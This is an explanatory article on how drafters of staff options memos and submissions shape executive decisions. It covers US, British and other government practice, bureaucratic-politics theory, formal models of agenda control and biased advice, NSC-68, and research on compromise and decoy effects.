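# How staff options memos have steered executive decisions in government

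## What is an options memo, and who writes it?

An options memo is a staff paper that sets out possible courses of action for an executive to choose from. It usually includes arguments for and against each option, and often a recommendation. The executive is whoever has the authority to decide, such as a president, a prime minister, a minister or a whole cabinet. The drafter is the official or adviser who writes the paper or controls its final text, and the choice set is the list of options the executive sees. Governments in Washington, London, Dublin and Wellington all use such papers, under different names. Because executives seldom see the alternatives a drafter left out, officials and scholars have long argued over how much of the decision the drafter makes.

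### The life of one paper

In June 1998 Bill Clinton received a four-page memo about savings accounts for poor families, now in the Clinton Library's *Miscellaneous Memos from Bruce Reed to President Clinton*. The plan was to match whatever a family saved for a first home, a college course or a small business. A Senate subcommittee would take up a bill by Senators Dan Coats and Tom Harkin that Wednesday, and Gene Sperling of the National Economic Council and Bruce Reed of the Domestic Policy Council wanted Clinton to take a position first. In other cases, the president asks for the memo. Two months later Sperling and Reed began one on long-term care by noting that Clinton had requested it.

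The two councils are White House offices that gather the views of departments and turn them into questions a president can answer. *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State* (Nou 2025) calls this work brokering, in which the president lets the councils generate options and test them in a managed debate. Most questions never reach the president. *How Presidents Use White House Policy Councils to Manage Administration Priorities* (Troy 2024) describes three layers of committee below the president. White House aides and agency officials sit on the lowest, deputy secretaries on the next, and cabinet secretaries and senior aides on the highest. Troy cites an Obama-era account that officials settled 95 percent of key national security decisions before the highest committee met. Keith Hennessey, who ran George W. Bush's National Economic Council, told McKenzie (2017), in *The Essentials of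 Making Presidential Decisions*, that a president never sees the easy decisions because the advisers already agree on them. The savings-account memo is an exception, since it went to the president even though nearly everyone agreed.

Sperling and Reed gave Clinton three options. He could endorse the Coats-Harkin bill with some changes, propose a similar but more expensive plan of his own, or propose a narrower one for home buyers only. They did not list staying out of the matter as an option. They listed six points in favor of endorsing the bill and five against. For the more expensive plan, they listed one point in favor and two against.

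Before a memo reaches the decision-maker, other offices comment on the draft and agree or object, a step known as clearance. In the White House, the staff secretary runs clearance. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) draws on interviews with people who held the post. Jerry Jones, who served Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, would take a paper with four or five choices, decide which offices should see it, and give them about two days to reply. He deliberately chose likely opponents. He would send a Treasury idea to Commerce, which he called its "natural enemy", to see whether it survived. James Cicconi, who did the job for George H. W. Bush, asked drafters why they had ignored a comment and could overrule them if their answer did not satisfy him.

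It matters who holds the text during this round. According to Troy, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski kept control of the interagency memos under Jimmy Carter. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had to go to the White House to change the wording, and he rarely had time.

Staff put a cover memo on top of the cleared paper, a short summary that is often the only part the executive reads. Jones recalled that Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page and would accept only a few sentences on the cover. The cover memo on the savings accounts, by the White House aide Sean Maloney, fills one page and is dated June 16, the day before the subcommittee was due to meet. Maloney told Clinton that all his advisers backed the first option and that no one supported the other two. Sperling and Reed's last page listed ten offices in favor, but added that the Department of Education feared an endorsement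 now would help Republicans extend the accounts to private schooling. Maloney passed on the risk, along with Harkin's promise to resist any such move, but did not mention that a cabinet department had raised it. There is no sign that he meant to hide anything, and a summary can leave out who raised an objection simply because it has to be short.

Both documents had lines for the president to mark, one for each option and one for further discussion. Once a president has marked such a paper, the staff secretary sends the decision back to the policy adviser who submitted the paper, and that adviser must get the departments to act. Jon Huntsman, another Nixon staff secretary, had at most 48 hours to follow up each of the president's notes, while the Clinton White House relied more on trust. In this case the result was a law, which Clinton signed on October 27. He thanked Coats and Harkin in the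 White House's *Statement by the President* (1998). The White House (1998) put the savings program at $125 million over five years, which matches the $25 million a year that Sperling and Reed had given as the bill's cost.

Presidents record national security decisions more formally. The Congressional Research Service (2019) distinguishes the memoranda that presidents and their advisers use for discussion from the documents that establish policy. CFR Education's classroom exercise *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (NSC)* teaches students to write the second kind, which records the option the president chose and then gives orders to each part of the government.

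### Submissions and cabinet papers

British ministers make decisions from submissions, which officials place in the red box of papers that each minister works through daily. According to the Institute for Government's guide for new ministers, *Making decisions in government* (2023), some submissions answer a minister's request for options and others come up through the department as problems arise. The Cabinet Office (2025) told Parliament that each department is responsible for its own submission template.

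The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released its version in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). Officials had to fit the issue, the recommendation and the deadline on one page, and the discussion on up to two more, so that a minister could finish reading in under five minutes. Where there was a choice, officials had to recommend one option, explain why they had discounted the others, and include a "do nothing" option if appropriate. They also had to name the most senior official who had cleared the text. DWP allowed annexes but warned that anything outside the main submission would probably go unread.

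Drafters have good reason to care about the first page. *Submissions*, a guide for civil servants, says that if the advice sounds sensible and the issue is not too contentious, ministers need only glance at the reasons. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government that a document would come with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary on top of that, then a private secretary's handwritten note. He saw this as a way for the department to control information and debate.

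Clearance in Whitehall can take far longer than the two days Jones allowed. Greenway, a former official, had seen drafts go around a department for months without the minister knowing about them (*Submissions of authority*, 2017). By the time the paper arrived, officials needed an answer at once. Greenway thought the sign-offs were at least as much for the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, who wants a united front, as for the minister.

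When a matter needs the agreement of other ministers, the minister takes a paper to cabinet or one of its committees. Officials may therefore work on the same question twice, first to help the minister choose and then to help the minister persuade colleagues. In New Zealand, officials draft the paper, but the Ministry for the Environment's *Cabinet paper guidance* states that it is the minister's paper and that officials should write it from the minister's perspective. The limit is ten pages. Under the ministry's *Memo to Ministers re Cabinet and Cabinet Committee processes*, a paper that misses the deadline, typically 10 a.m. on the Thursday before the meeting, is held over to the next meeting.

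Cabinets record their decisions in minutes. The official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, in *Decision-making within government*, quoted the Cabinet Office's 2001 guide for minute-takers. According to the guide, the first purpose of a minute was to set out the conclusions, so that people knew what to do, and the second was to give the reasons. British ministers can also settle a matter by letter instead of meeting, which they call a write-round.

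| | US presidential decision memo | British submission | Cabinet paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author in name | White House advisers | Officials | The sponsoring minister |
| Reader | The president | One minister | Ministers together |
| Length | A few pages plus a cover memo | About three pages plus annexes (DWP) | Up to ten pages (New Zealand) |
| Clearance | The staff secretary circulates the draft | The drafter collects sign-offs | Consultation before the paper goes in |
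| Record of the choice | A marked line, or a directive | The minister's written reply | Minutes |

Governments differ most over whether the drafter must offer a choice. The US Department of the Interior's *Guidance on Decision Briefing Documents and Options Documents* requires staff to give the secretary at least two options, including taking no action, with an approval line for each. The Queensland Government's *Coversheet* provides one form for nearly every kind of cabinet submission, but the rule on options varies by kind. In a policy submission, the minister makes a recommendation and lists options only where necessary, while a policy memorandum must include options and has no recommendation.

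Charles Berlin, chief of staff of the US National Security Agency's signals intelligence directorate, described what a good options paper contains in *The Bald Truth*, a column for the agency's staff (Berlin 2004). He wanted to explain why the agency's leaders kept reversing decisions within a day. He blamed the "point solution" briefing, in which a clever subordinate argues for a single answer and doesn't mention the alternatives, to avoid stirring up opposition. The leader agrees, then reverses the decision when one new fact arrives, because nobody had weighed it against anything else. Berlin recommended an "options brief" instead. It should usually include the options of doing nothing, going part of the way, going all the way and taking a low-cost approach, along with the rival organization's proposal and something unconventional. The drafter scores each option against stated criteria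 in a table and only then recommends one. The rival's proposal is the option a drafter has most reason to leave out. None of the official rules above explicitly requires it, although Interior's staff must describe the views of each interested bureau if the matter is complex.

### Why executives depend on the drafter

The most obvious reason staff write options memos is that executives face so many decisions. Troy speaks of thousands in a presidential term, and Greenway of thousands over the life of a parliament. Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, in *Complexity and Courage in US Federal Executive Decisionmaking*, repeat a standard point from decision research that no one can make a fully rational choice, because it would mean listing every alternative, working out all its consequences and comparing them against one's values. Officials do part of that work in advance. Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies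 and Policy Ideas*, a review of research on policy officials, adds that politicians short of time concentrate on a few priorities and look to their ministries for ideas even on those.

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument that a political master faces the trained official as an amateur faces an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or an elected president. He thought officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. The size of the advantage seems to vary. Bach describes Johan Christensen's comparison of tax reform in New Zealand and Ireland. New Zealand's finance officials were specialist economists who pressed their clear ideas on ministers, while Ireland's were generalists who took far more of their direction from politicians.

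In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would be disastrous, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. With effort, the superior learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior learns this, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his favorite, and she accepts it if their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

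Suppose a minister masters one question in five (*E* = 0.2) and her officials master seven in ten (*e* = 0.7). The officials' choice then prevails 56 percent of the time, although she signs everything and nobody has deceived her. Overload and urgency lower *E* and shift control to the officials. The minister could read more, but the likelier she is to overrule her officials, the less they gain from doing the work, so *e* falls. The basic model has no choice set, because the subordinate proposes only one project. The drafter of an options memo also chooses the alternatives listed beside it.

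### Allison's three models

Political scientists came to the subject through foreign policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) asked how analysts explain what governments do, using the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as his test case. He distinguished three models and compared them to three ways of explaining a chess game that an observer can follow only on a screen.

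Allison's Model I, the rational policy model, treats the nation as a single actor with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of what would follow from each. The analyst explains an act by finding the goal that made it reasonable. Two specialists on the Soviet Union, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, used this approach to explain the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because it was also installing a costlier and more visible type of missile than a probe would need. Allison thought most analysts reasoned like this without noticing. On this view, it hardly matters who wrote the options memo, because the analyst attributes the alternatives to the nation as a whole.

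Model II, organizational process, describes a government as a loose alliance of large, semi-independent organizations that each follow standard procedures. The government's apparent choices are the output of those procedures, and the best guide to what the organizations will produce today is what they were already equipped to produce yesterday. This suggests that an options memo will mostly contain things that departments already know how to do.

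Model III, bureaucratic politics, imagines a chess game in which several players with different aims share control of the pieces and bargain over each move. A player may use the black rook to help lose a black knight, with no gain for black, because the rook then becomes the main guardian of the palace on its side of the board. Government action likewise results from bargaining among officials of different rank, and it need not match what any of them wanted. In this model, an options memo is one of the things officials fight over, and its drafter is one of the players. The model gave its name to a school of research. Leslie Gelb and Morton Halperin drew from it a set of rules for how officials play the game, while Stephen Krasner attacked it for overlooking the fact that the president chooses the players.

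## How can the drafter steer a choice that the executive still makes?

Gelb and Halperin drew their rules from experience in the Pentagon, where both had worked under Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s. Both also had key roles in preparing the Pentagon Papers, the department's secret history of its decisions on Vietnam. In *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (1972), they argued that much of what a president does looks senseless to anyone who expects a rational weighing of alternatives, but is easier to explain as the work of officials who pursue their organizations' interests, their own interests and their beliefs about what is right.

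Gelb and Halperin's first commandment is that officials do not discuss domestic politics on matters of war and peace. At Harry Truman's May 1948 meeting on whether to recognize Israel, Secretary of State George Marshall opposed recognition and objected that Truman's counsel, Clark Clifford, would not even be in the room unless politics were involved. Gelb and Halperin thought this taboo was harmful because officials who don't know a president's political views rely on their own ideas of what the public will accept, and use them to keep information or options from him. The second commandment is to say what will convince, whether or not you believe it. Halperin told Time magazine that often neither the writers nor the readers of the Vietnam memos believed the arguments in them.

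In the longer version that *Harper's* published in June 1972, Gelb and Halperin also advised officials to support the consensus option, veto the others, predict dire consequences and argue about timing instead of substance. The remaining commandments covered leaking, ignoring unwelcome orders, keeping information from likely opponents and not resigning over policy. The list is half satire, and two insiders picked the examples, so it is better evidence that such tactics existed than of how common they were.

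*Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2006) has a chapter on tactics called "Maneuvers to Affect Information". *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War* (Ahne and McBrien, 2012) picks out three of these. An official can go around the formal channels, keep people with unwelcome facts away from senior officials, or arrange the reporting so that senior officials see only what he wants them to see. A drafter can use all three and also shape the options themselves.

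### Shaping the options

The drafter can first steer the choice in the sentence that states what the executive has to decide. If the question is how fast to act, it already excludes inaction. McManus (2024), in *Operating Successfully within the Bureaucracy Domain of Warfare*, a guide for American policy officials, recommends a quick way to produce three options: one that takes effect in days or weeks, one that takes months, and one that may take years. The executive gets a real trade-off between speed and strength, but all three options assume that the government will act. McManus also warns officials that the status quo is usually an option, whether or not the paper lists it.

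How officials define the question can also determine whether they agree. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech against building a ballistic missile defense, then announced near the end that the United States would build one. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of Halperin's book, recounts that he had changed the question from whether to build a shield against the Soviet Union, which he thought futile, to whether to build a light system against China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators described the same system as the beginning of a large shield against the Soviets. The initial construction looked no different from what such a shield would have required.

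A drafter can steer the choice by leaving an option out, which is simpler than arguing against it. A drafter who lists an option has to give reasons for rejecting it, but nobody asks for reasons when the option is missing, and the executive has to notice the omission unaided. According to Gelb and Halperin, no official dared to write Lyndon Johnson a plan for heading off a McCarthyite reaction from the right. As a result, nobody questioned his assumptions about what the public would accept.

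A straw-man option makes a paper appear to offer a choice. In the classic version, as McManus tells it, option A is global thermonuclear war, option B is what the adviser wants and option C is total surrender. McManus thinks an adviser could try this only once before losing all credibility. The tactic is harder to object to when the outer options are things a government might actually do. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal placed his request for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan between alternatives of roughly 10,000 and 85,000. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks*, in The National Interest, counted this as an example of the same style. The middle option may also gain support from the compromise effect, the tendency to favor an option that lies between two extremes.

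A drafter can bundle a measure the executive would refuse with one she wants. Suppose she values one measure at +6 and another at −4. If she can decide on them separately, she accepts only the first. If the paper offers them only as a package, the package is worth +2 to her and she accepts both. Gelb told Time that the Vietnam papers gave everyone something. Officials who wanted serious negotiations got a pause in the bombing, and officials who wanted more bombing got that too, although the two often contradicted each other. The purpose was to keep everyone's support, but a president who accepts such a package also accepts parts he might have refused on their own.

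### Supplying the facts

Executives compare options by their costs and consequences, and the drafter usually supplies the estimates of both. Forecasts are especially useful to a drafter because nobody can check them before the executive decides. McNamara's case against a heavy missile shield depended on a forecast. He argued that the two sides could each spend $4 billion, $40 billion or $400 billion and end up where they had started, because the Soviets would build enough extra warheads to cancel the shield. If he was right about the Soviets, the shield was worthless at any price, and its design hardly mattered. An executive who doubted him would have needed someone else to supply a different forecast.

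A drafter can steer a choice without intending to. *Informing the Leader*, a study of 5,400 texts from US crises during the Cold War, found that advisers' posts affected what information they gave and how uncertain it was. Some advisers concentrated on an adversary's politics, which are hard to assess, and others on its military, which is easier. Their posts did not affect which policies they promoted, contrary to the usual theories of bureaucratic politics. A leader who listens mainly to military advisers may therefore get a more confident picture than one who listens mainly to diplomats, even if none of them is trying to promote a policy.

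Henry Kissinger, as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, had more direct control over the information that reached the president. Ahne and McBrien, relying on a history by the former CIA official John Helgerson, report that no intelligence reached Nixon until Kissinger or one of his senior staff had screened it. Nixon took reports directly only from the CIA's director, not from lower-ranking officers. Ahne and McBrien partly blame this arrangement for the White House's failure to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. But it is hard to say how far Kissinger was steering Nixon, because Nixon helped to limit the information he received. He had distrusted the intelligence agencies since his campaign and wanted to run foreign policy from the White House.

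### Managing the paper's route

During clearance, a drafter can try to get every office to agree before the executive sees the paper. The executive then has no sign that there was a dispute and no one to ask about the other side. Halperin told Time that officials working on Vietnam tended to settle on a common set of reasons because they worried that any differences might make the president unwilling to act. Under Secretary of State George Ball opposed the bombing but endorsed one of the proposals for it because he thought nobody would take him seriously again if he rejected them all. Anyone reading the paper would have taken his endorsement for agreement. Halperin blamed much of this on Johnson, whose wish for consensus led to compromises that set no priorities.

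The writer of the cover memo decides which objections reach the executive and whether to say who raised them, as with Clinton's savings-account memo. Officials who know this go directly to the person drafting the document. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, a former official advises finding out who "owns the paper", and recalls people asking how a particular line had got into the State of the Union address. It got there through a conversation with the speechwriter.

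A paper that arrives late can leave the executive able only to say yes or no. The British submissions that Greenway described arrived too late for the minister to ask for anything different. Staff can also steer a decision by delaying it. In the years before the 1973 war, the State Department wanted to move quickly toward an agreement between Egypt and Israel, while Kissinger wanted a stalemate that would push the Arabs toward Washington. Ahne and McBrien describe how he stalled through a secret channel to Hafiz Ismail, the Egyptian president's security adviser. He told the Israeli ambassador that he planned "to say next to nothing". This let him hold up State's plan without anyone formally rejecting it. Executives use timing as well. In January 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money for the missile shield but put off the decision to build it while he tried for arms talks.

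Finally, a drafter can limit who sees the paper, because people who haven't read it can't object to it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the CIA's leaders persuaded John F. Kennedy to exclude most of the government's experts, and they took their papers with them after each briefing. But a small readership can also make a paper more candid. Halperin distinguished formal papers that everyone above a certain rank would see, papers with a somewhat smaller circulation, and notes written only for a boss or a friend. Officials were most candid in the private notes, which the fewest people could correct, because they assumed that everything else would eventually become public.

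### Take it or leave it

Most of these techniques work best on a busy or trusting reader. Agenda control, the power to decide which questions and options reach the executive, works even when the executive reads every page and makes no mistakes. Allison's account of bureaucratic politics does little to explain why. Bendor and Hammond, in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), criticized it for including too many variables.

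*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, models decisions about public spending. An agency proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a budget fixed in advance takes effect. The same reasoning applies to a drafter who sends an executive a single proposal.

Suppose a program now gets no money. The minister would ideally give it $40 million, and her officials want $85 million. She cares only about how far the budget is from $40 million, in either direction. If the paper lets her choose only between one figure and no funding, she will accept any figure up to $80 million, which is as far from $40 million as zero is. (The model assumes that she says yes when she is indifferent.) The officials therefore propose $80 million. The minister understands the paper and chooses according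 to her own preferences, but she spends twice what she wanted.

How much the officials can get depends on what the program receives if she says no. If it already receives 30, she is 10 short of her ideal of 40 and will accept nothing above 50. In general, if the status quo *q* is below 40, her limit is 80 − *q*.

| Status quo | Most the minister will accept | What the officials do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
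| −5 | 85 | Propose 85 | 85 |
| 0 | 80 | Propose 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 50 | Propose 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | Nothing | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | Nothing | 60 |

A negative status quo means that doing nothing is worse than having no program, as in a crisis. When the status quo is −5, the officials get everything they want. This is why drafters are well advised to predict dire consequences. If officials can persuade the minister that inaction is worse than she thought, they raise the limit of what she will accept without saying anything about their own proposal. A deadline also raises that limit if missing it would do serious harm.

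When the status quo is 60, the officials do best by proposing nothing. The minister would like to cut the budget to 40, but she can't if only the officials can make proposals. An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* claimed that for every publicized decision a president makes, the officials just below make a hundred that matter as much, and that these smaller decisions lock the president into a course. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, those officials are moving the status quo. If the minister's officials raise spending from 0 to 60 through a series of small commitments, they do so without having to ask her, though they could have had 80 from a formal proposal.

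A rule that papers must contain several options does little to help the minister. A paper offering 80 or nothing would satisfy the US Department of the Interior's rule. If the officials had to add a third option, they could add 100 as a straw man. This would not fool a fully rational minister, but it would meet the requirement, and she would still choose 80.

Being able to demand another option would help her far more. If she can send the paper back and get her ideal of $40 million without delay, she will accept nothing worse, and the officials may as well propose it from the start. But sending a paper back usually takes time, and the officials can depart from her ideal only as far as she will tolerate to avoid the delay. If she minds the delay as much as being $10 million away from her ideal, they can propose $50 million and she will sign it.

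A second author can have the same effect. Suppose the finance ministry, which wants to spend only 10, can add its own figure to the paper. The minister's ideal is 40, so she would choose 10, which is 30 away, over her officials' 80, which is 40 away. To win, her officials would have to propose less than 70. The finance ministry would then have to raise its figure, and the two sides would keep moving closer to her ideal until both proposed about 40. Multiple advocacy, in which advisers with opposed views argue in front of the executive, rests partly on the hope that rivals will restrain each other in this way.

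Agenda control does not require a single drafter. In *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics* (1986), Hammond argued that an organization's structure works as an agenda because it determines which options people compare at each level. Suppose there are four possible budgets of $10 million, $35 million, $60 million and $85 million, and a minister who would choose $35 million if she saw them all. She has one deputy who wants to spend nothing and another who wants to spend $70 million, and each sends her the option he prefers from the two he handles. If the low-spending deputy handles $10 million and $35 million and the other handles $60 million and $85 million, she sees $10 million and $60 million and picks $60 million. If the deputies trade $35 million for $60 million, she sees $10 million and $85 million and picks $10 million. The reorganization cuts the budget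 by $50 million although nobody has changed their mind, and she never sees the $35 million option under either arrangement.

Real officials may have less power over the outcome than Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests, or more. The model assumes that the officials know exactly what the minister wants. If they are unsure whether she will accept 80 or only 60, they may ask for less to be safe. The model also covers only one decision, whereas a minister who feels cornered can remember it next time. She can often cross out a figure and write in her own, too. But the minister in the model knows what every option would mean for her, while a real minister may not know that a workable program at 40 exists, or may have to take her officials' word for what it would achieve.

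### Advice from a biased expert

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this last problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but he wants her to act on it slightly differently than she would choose to, and she knows this. Crawford and Sobel asked how much she can learn from what he tells her.

Suppose a minister has to decide how much flood defense to build. The amount needed is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only her officials know it. She wants to build exactly that amount, while they want 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what she builds and what that side wants, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

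The officials cannot credibly report an exact figure. Suppose the need is 0.5, but they want the executive to build 0.6. If she took their figure at face value, they would report 0.6. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, they would report 0.7. Each larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, until she could learn nothing from the number.

The officials can still credibly tell her whether the need is low or high if the dividing line is 0.3. When they report "low", she builds 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3. When they report "high", she builds 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. If the need is 0.2, the officials want 0.3. Reporting "low" gets them 0.15 less than they want, while "high" would get them 0.35 more, so they truthfully report "low". If the need is exactly 0.3, they want 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so they have no preference.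 If the need is above 0.3, they prefer to report "high", which is also truthful.

This is the most she can learn. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in this case, a report can have *N* grades only if 2*N*(*N* − 1) × *b* is less than 1, where *b* is the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 for two grades and 1.2 for three, so three is too many. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two grades are too many and the minister learns nothing. At any level of bias, it is also possible that she ignores the officials and they have no reason to say anything useful.

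The minister's average loss is 0.083 if she hears nothing and builds 0.5. A two-grade report reduces it to 0.031. If she let the officials decide, they would build 0.1 too much every time, but her loss would be only 0.01. Wouter Dessein argued in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice and keep the decision when the expert's bias is small compared with what she doesn't know. In this example, most of the harm comes from information she loses because she can't trust the officials, and only a third comes from their bias itself.

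In Crawford and Sobel's model, advisers face no penalty for what they say, and nobody can check it. Officials in a real department have reputations to protect, and other offices check many of their claims during clearance. McManus warns that an adviser can pass off throwaway options only once, but that warning doesn't apply in the model, where the adviser writes only one paper. The minister in the model also knows exactly how biased her officials are and corrects for it. A real minister may be worse off, because one who is new to the department may not know which way the officials lean.

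Officials who never lie and show the minister everything they find can still steer her by deciding when to stop looking. Brocas and Carrillo (2004) asked whether someone can influence a fully rational person who has different aims, and controlling the flow of evidence is one way to do it. Suppose a minister thinks a program has a 40 percent chance of working and will approve it at 50 percent. Her officials run one small study after another and give her every result. They stop as soon as her estimate reaches 50 percent, and otherwise continue until it is clear the program would fail.

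On average, new evidence leaves a rational person's estimate unchanged, so her estimate must still average 40 percent when the studies stop. Since it always ends at either 50 or 0, it must end at 50, and the officials must get their program, 80 percent of the time. The program would work only 40 percent of the time. If they had continued until the answer was certain, she would have approved it in only 40 percent of cases. To protect herself, she would have to decide in advance how many studies to run.

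An executive may also be able to choose less biased officials. If the flood minister could find officials who wanted only 0.05 too much, they could credibly give her three grades instead of two, and her average loss would fall by about half. This supports Krasner's objection that the president picks the players. He pressed it on democratic grounds, asking what sense it would make to vote a president out if officials and their routines trapped every president. Choosing officials offers less protection in Britain, where ministers inherit most of theirs from the previous government.

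## Does putting the favored option in the middle work?

The minister in Romer and Rosenthal's model ignores a straw-man option because she already knows how much she values every option. Officials who place their favored option between two extremes are assuming that real executives are less sure. The extremes might make the middle option look sensible, or they might fill the page so that the executive doesn't notice the lack of serious alternatives. Experiments have tested whether people lean toward the middle, while the documents provide more evidence about whether the executive had a serious alternative.

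### NSC-68's four courses

In April 1950 Harry Truman received *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council report on how to respond to a Soviet Union that now had the atomic bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote it. According to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding.

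Nitze set out four courses of action: continuing current policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and more rapidly building up the political, economic and military strength of the non-communist world. He put the build-up last, as the option left after he had rejected the others. It was a middle option only in the sense that it lay between isolation and war.

Present policy also sat between the extremes, so a president who simply disliked extremes could have chosen either it or the build-up. Nitze argued that present policy, the most obvious rival to the build-up, would end in isolation anyway, which would make it a slower version of one of the extremes. He wrote that Soviet military power was growing faster than American power, so allies would lose confidence and drift toward neutrality, and the United States would retreat to its own hemisphere without ever having decided to.

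Nitze also rejected negotiation as a separate course of action, calling it only a means of winning support for the build-up and recording its results. He rejected a smaller build-up too, the alternative a president worried about money would most want to see, warning that half-measures would cost more and be more dangerous because they might invite a war. His program included higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending, but his chapter on the four courses gave no total cost, so Truman could not have used it to compare the whole program with half of it.

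Isolation and war were not pure straw men, since both had supporters in the United States and Nitze answered them at some length. He conceded that one argument for war was powerful, namely that free countries might not mobilize fully without one. But he replied that atomic bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviets surrender, that they could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

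The layout did not win Truman's approval on its own. According to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), the government had neither formally approved NSC-68 nor begun to carry it out when the Korean War broke out in June, eleven weeks after the report's date. The vast build-up came after the invasion, so it is hard to attribute it to the arrangement of the options.

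### Option Two and Option B

People often credit Henry Kissinger with a version of McManus's joke in which the middle option is current policy. Kissinger made the same complaint seriously in *White House Years*, his memoir of Nixon's first term. In the extracts in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that departments exist to develop one preferred policy, and that if a president forces them to offer options, they put an absurd alternative on each side of it. He added that a president who knew nothing could satisfy them by picking Option Two every time.

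Kissinger was not a neutral witness. He had warned Nixon about straw men as early as December 1968, and distrust of the departments was a good argument for giving his own staff more control over the papers. In his account, the president picks the middle option because the other two are absurd, which doesn't require any psychological bias toward the middle. Such a paper leaves the president able only to approve or reject a single recommendation, and Kissinger thought Eisenhower's formal procedures carried a similar danger.

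Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts called the device "Option B" in a passage of their book *The Irony of Vietnam* quoted by The National Interest. They added that it could equally be "C", depending on which option lay between the extremes, and in the Vietnam papers of November 1964 it was C. The Weekly Standard (2009) later applied the label to George W. Bush's early course in Iraq, which fell between merely keeping some pressure on Saddam Hussein and refusing to invade without more troops and allies.

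Gelb and Betts also offered a less sinister explanation for middle options. In their account, officials first bargained their way to an Option B that both hawks and doves could accept, then added the extremes around it. A favored option in the middle is therefore weak evidence that anyone set out to trick the reader, although the president still ends up with only one usable option.

### Compromise effects and decoys

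Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in a 1989 study of consumers. In 1992 he and Tversky used a more general term, extremeness aversion, for the tendency of an option to look better in the middle of a choice set than at its edge.

Suppose people choose between A and B, where B does more and costs more. Someone then adds C, which does still more and costs still more. The compromise effect occurs if B's share of the choices that go to either A or B rises:

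B's share against A = B ÷ (A + B)

Suppose A and B first split the choices 50–50. After C is added, A gets 25 percent, B gets 50 and C gets 25. B's share of the choices that went to A or B has risen from 50 percent to 67 percent (50 ÷ 75). If C had drawn equally from both, A and B would each have kept 37.5 percent, and B's share of those choices would have stayed at 50 percent.

A drafter who wants B has gained nothing in this example, because half the readers chose B before and half choose it now. Adding C moved some of A's supporters to B, but just as many of B's supporters moved to C, and one reader in four now picks the extreme. The drafter gains only if B's share of all the choices rises, which would break a rule in many models of choice that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. The best extreme for the drafter is one that changes how B looks but that almost nobody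 chooses. If only 4 percent choose C, for example, while A falls to 30 percent, B rises to 66 percent, a gain of 16 points.

An added option that few people choose but that shifts choices among the others is a decoy. The best-known kind works differently from an extreme, as four possible flood schemes illustrate:

| Scheme | Cost | Homes protected |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 100 |
| B | $20 million | 180 |
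| C, the extreme | $40 million | 240 |
| D, the decoy | $22 million | 160 |

A minister who cares mostly about homes has a good reason to choose C. Under the definition in *Context Effects without Context* (2005), an option that produces a compromise effect must, like C, be one that no other option beats on every count. Nobody has a reason to choose D, which costs more than B and protects fewer homes. But D protects more homes than A, so A does not beat it on every count as B does. D therefore gives the reader a reason to like B that does not apply to A.

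Most of the straw-man options in the jokes would work poorly in a real memo. Nuclear war is worse than every other option on the list, so including it helps the favored option no more than it helps its rivals. If the favored option has a serious rival, the drafter needs an extreme option that the reader can take seriously.

### What the experiments found

Few of the experiments concern public policy. Kaisa Herne tested both kinds of added option in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) and found evidence that they could reverse people's preferences between government programs. But the programs were described only by numbers on a few scales. A minister choosing between real programs would also know who backed each one and what happened the last time somebody tried it.

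In six later survey experiments, which used policies that American respondents would recognize, adding an extreme proposal made the moderate proposal on the same side look more centrist and raised support for it. The respondents' own positions showed no sign of moving, so the extreme proposal seems to have changed how they saw the moderate one rather than what they wanted. If executives react the same way, a drafter needs only one extreme option, on the same side as the favored one. In NSC-68, the war option would have made the build-up look moderate, and isolation would have done the same for present policy.

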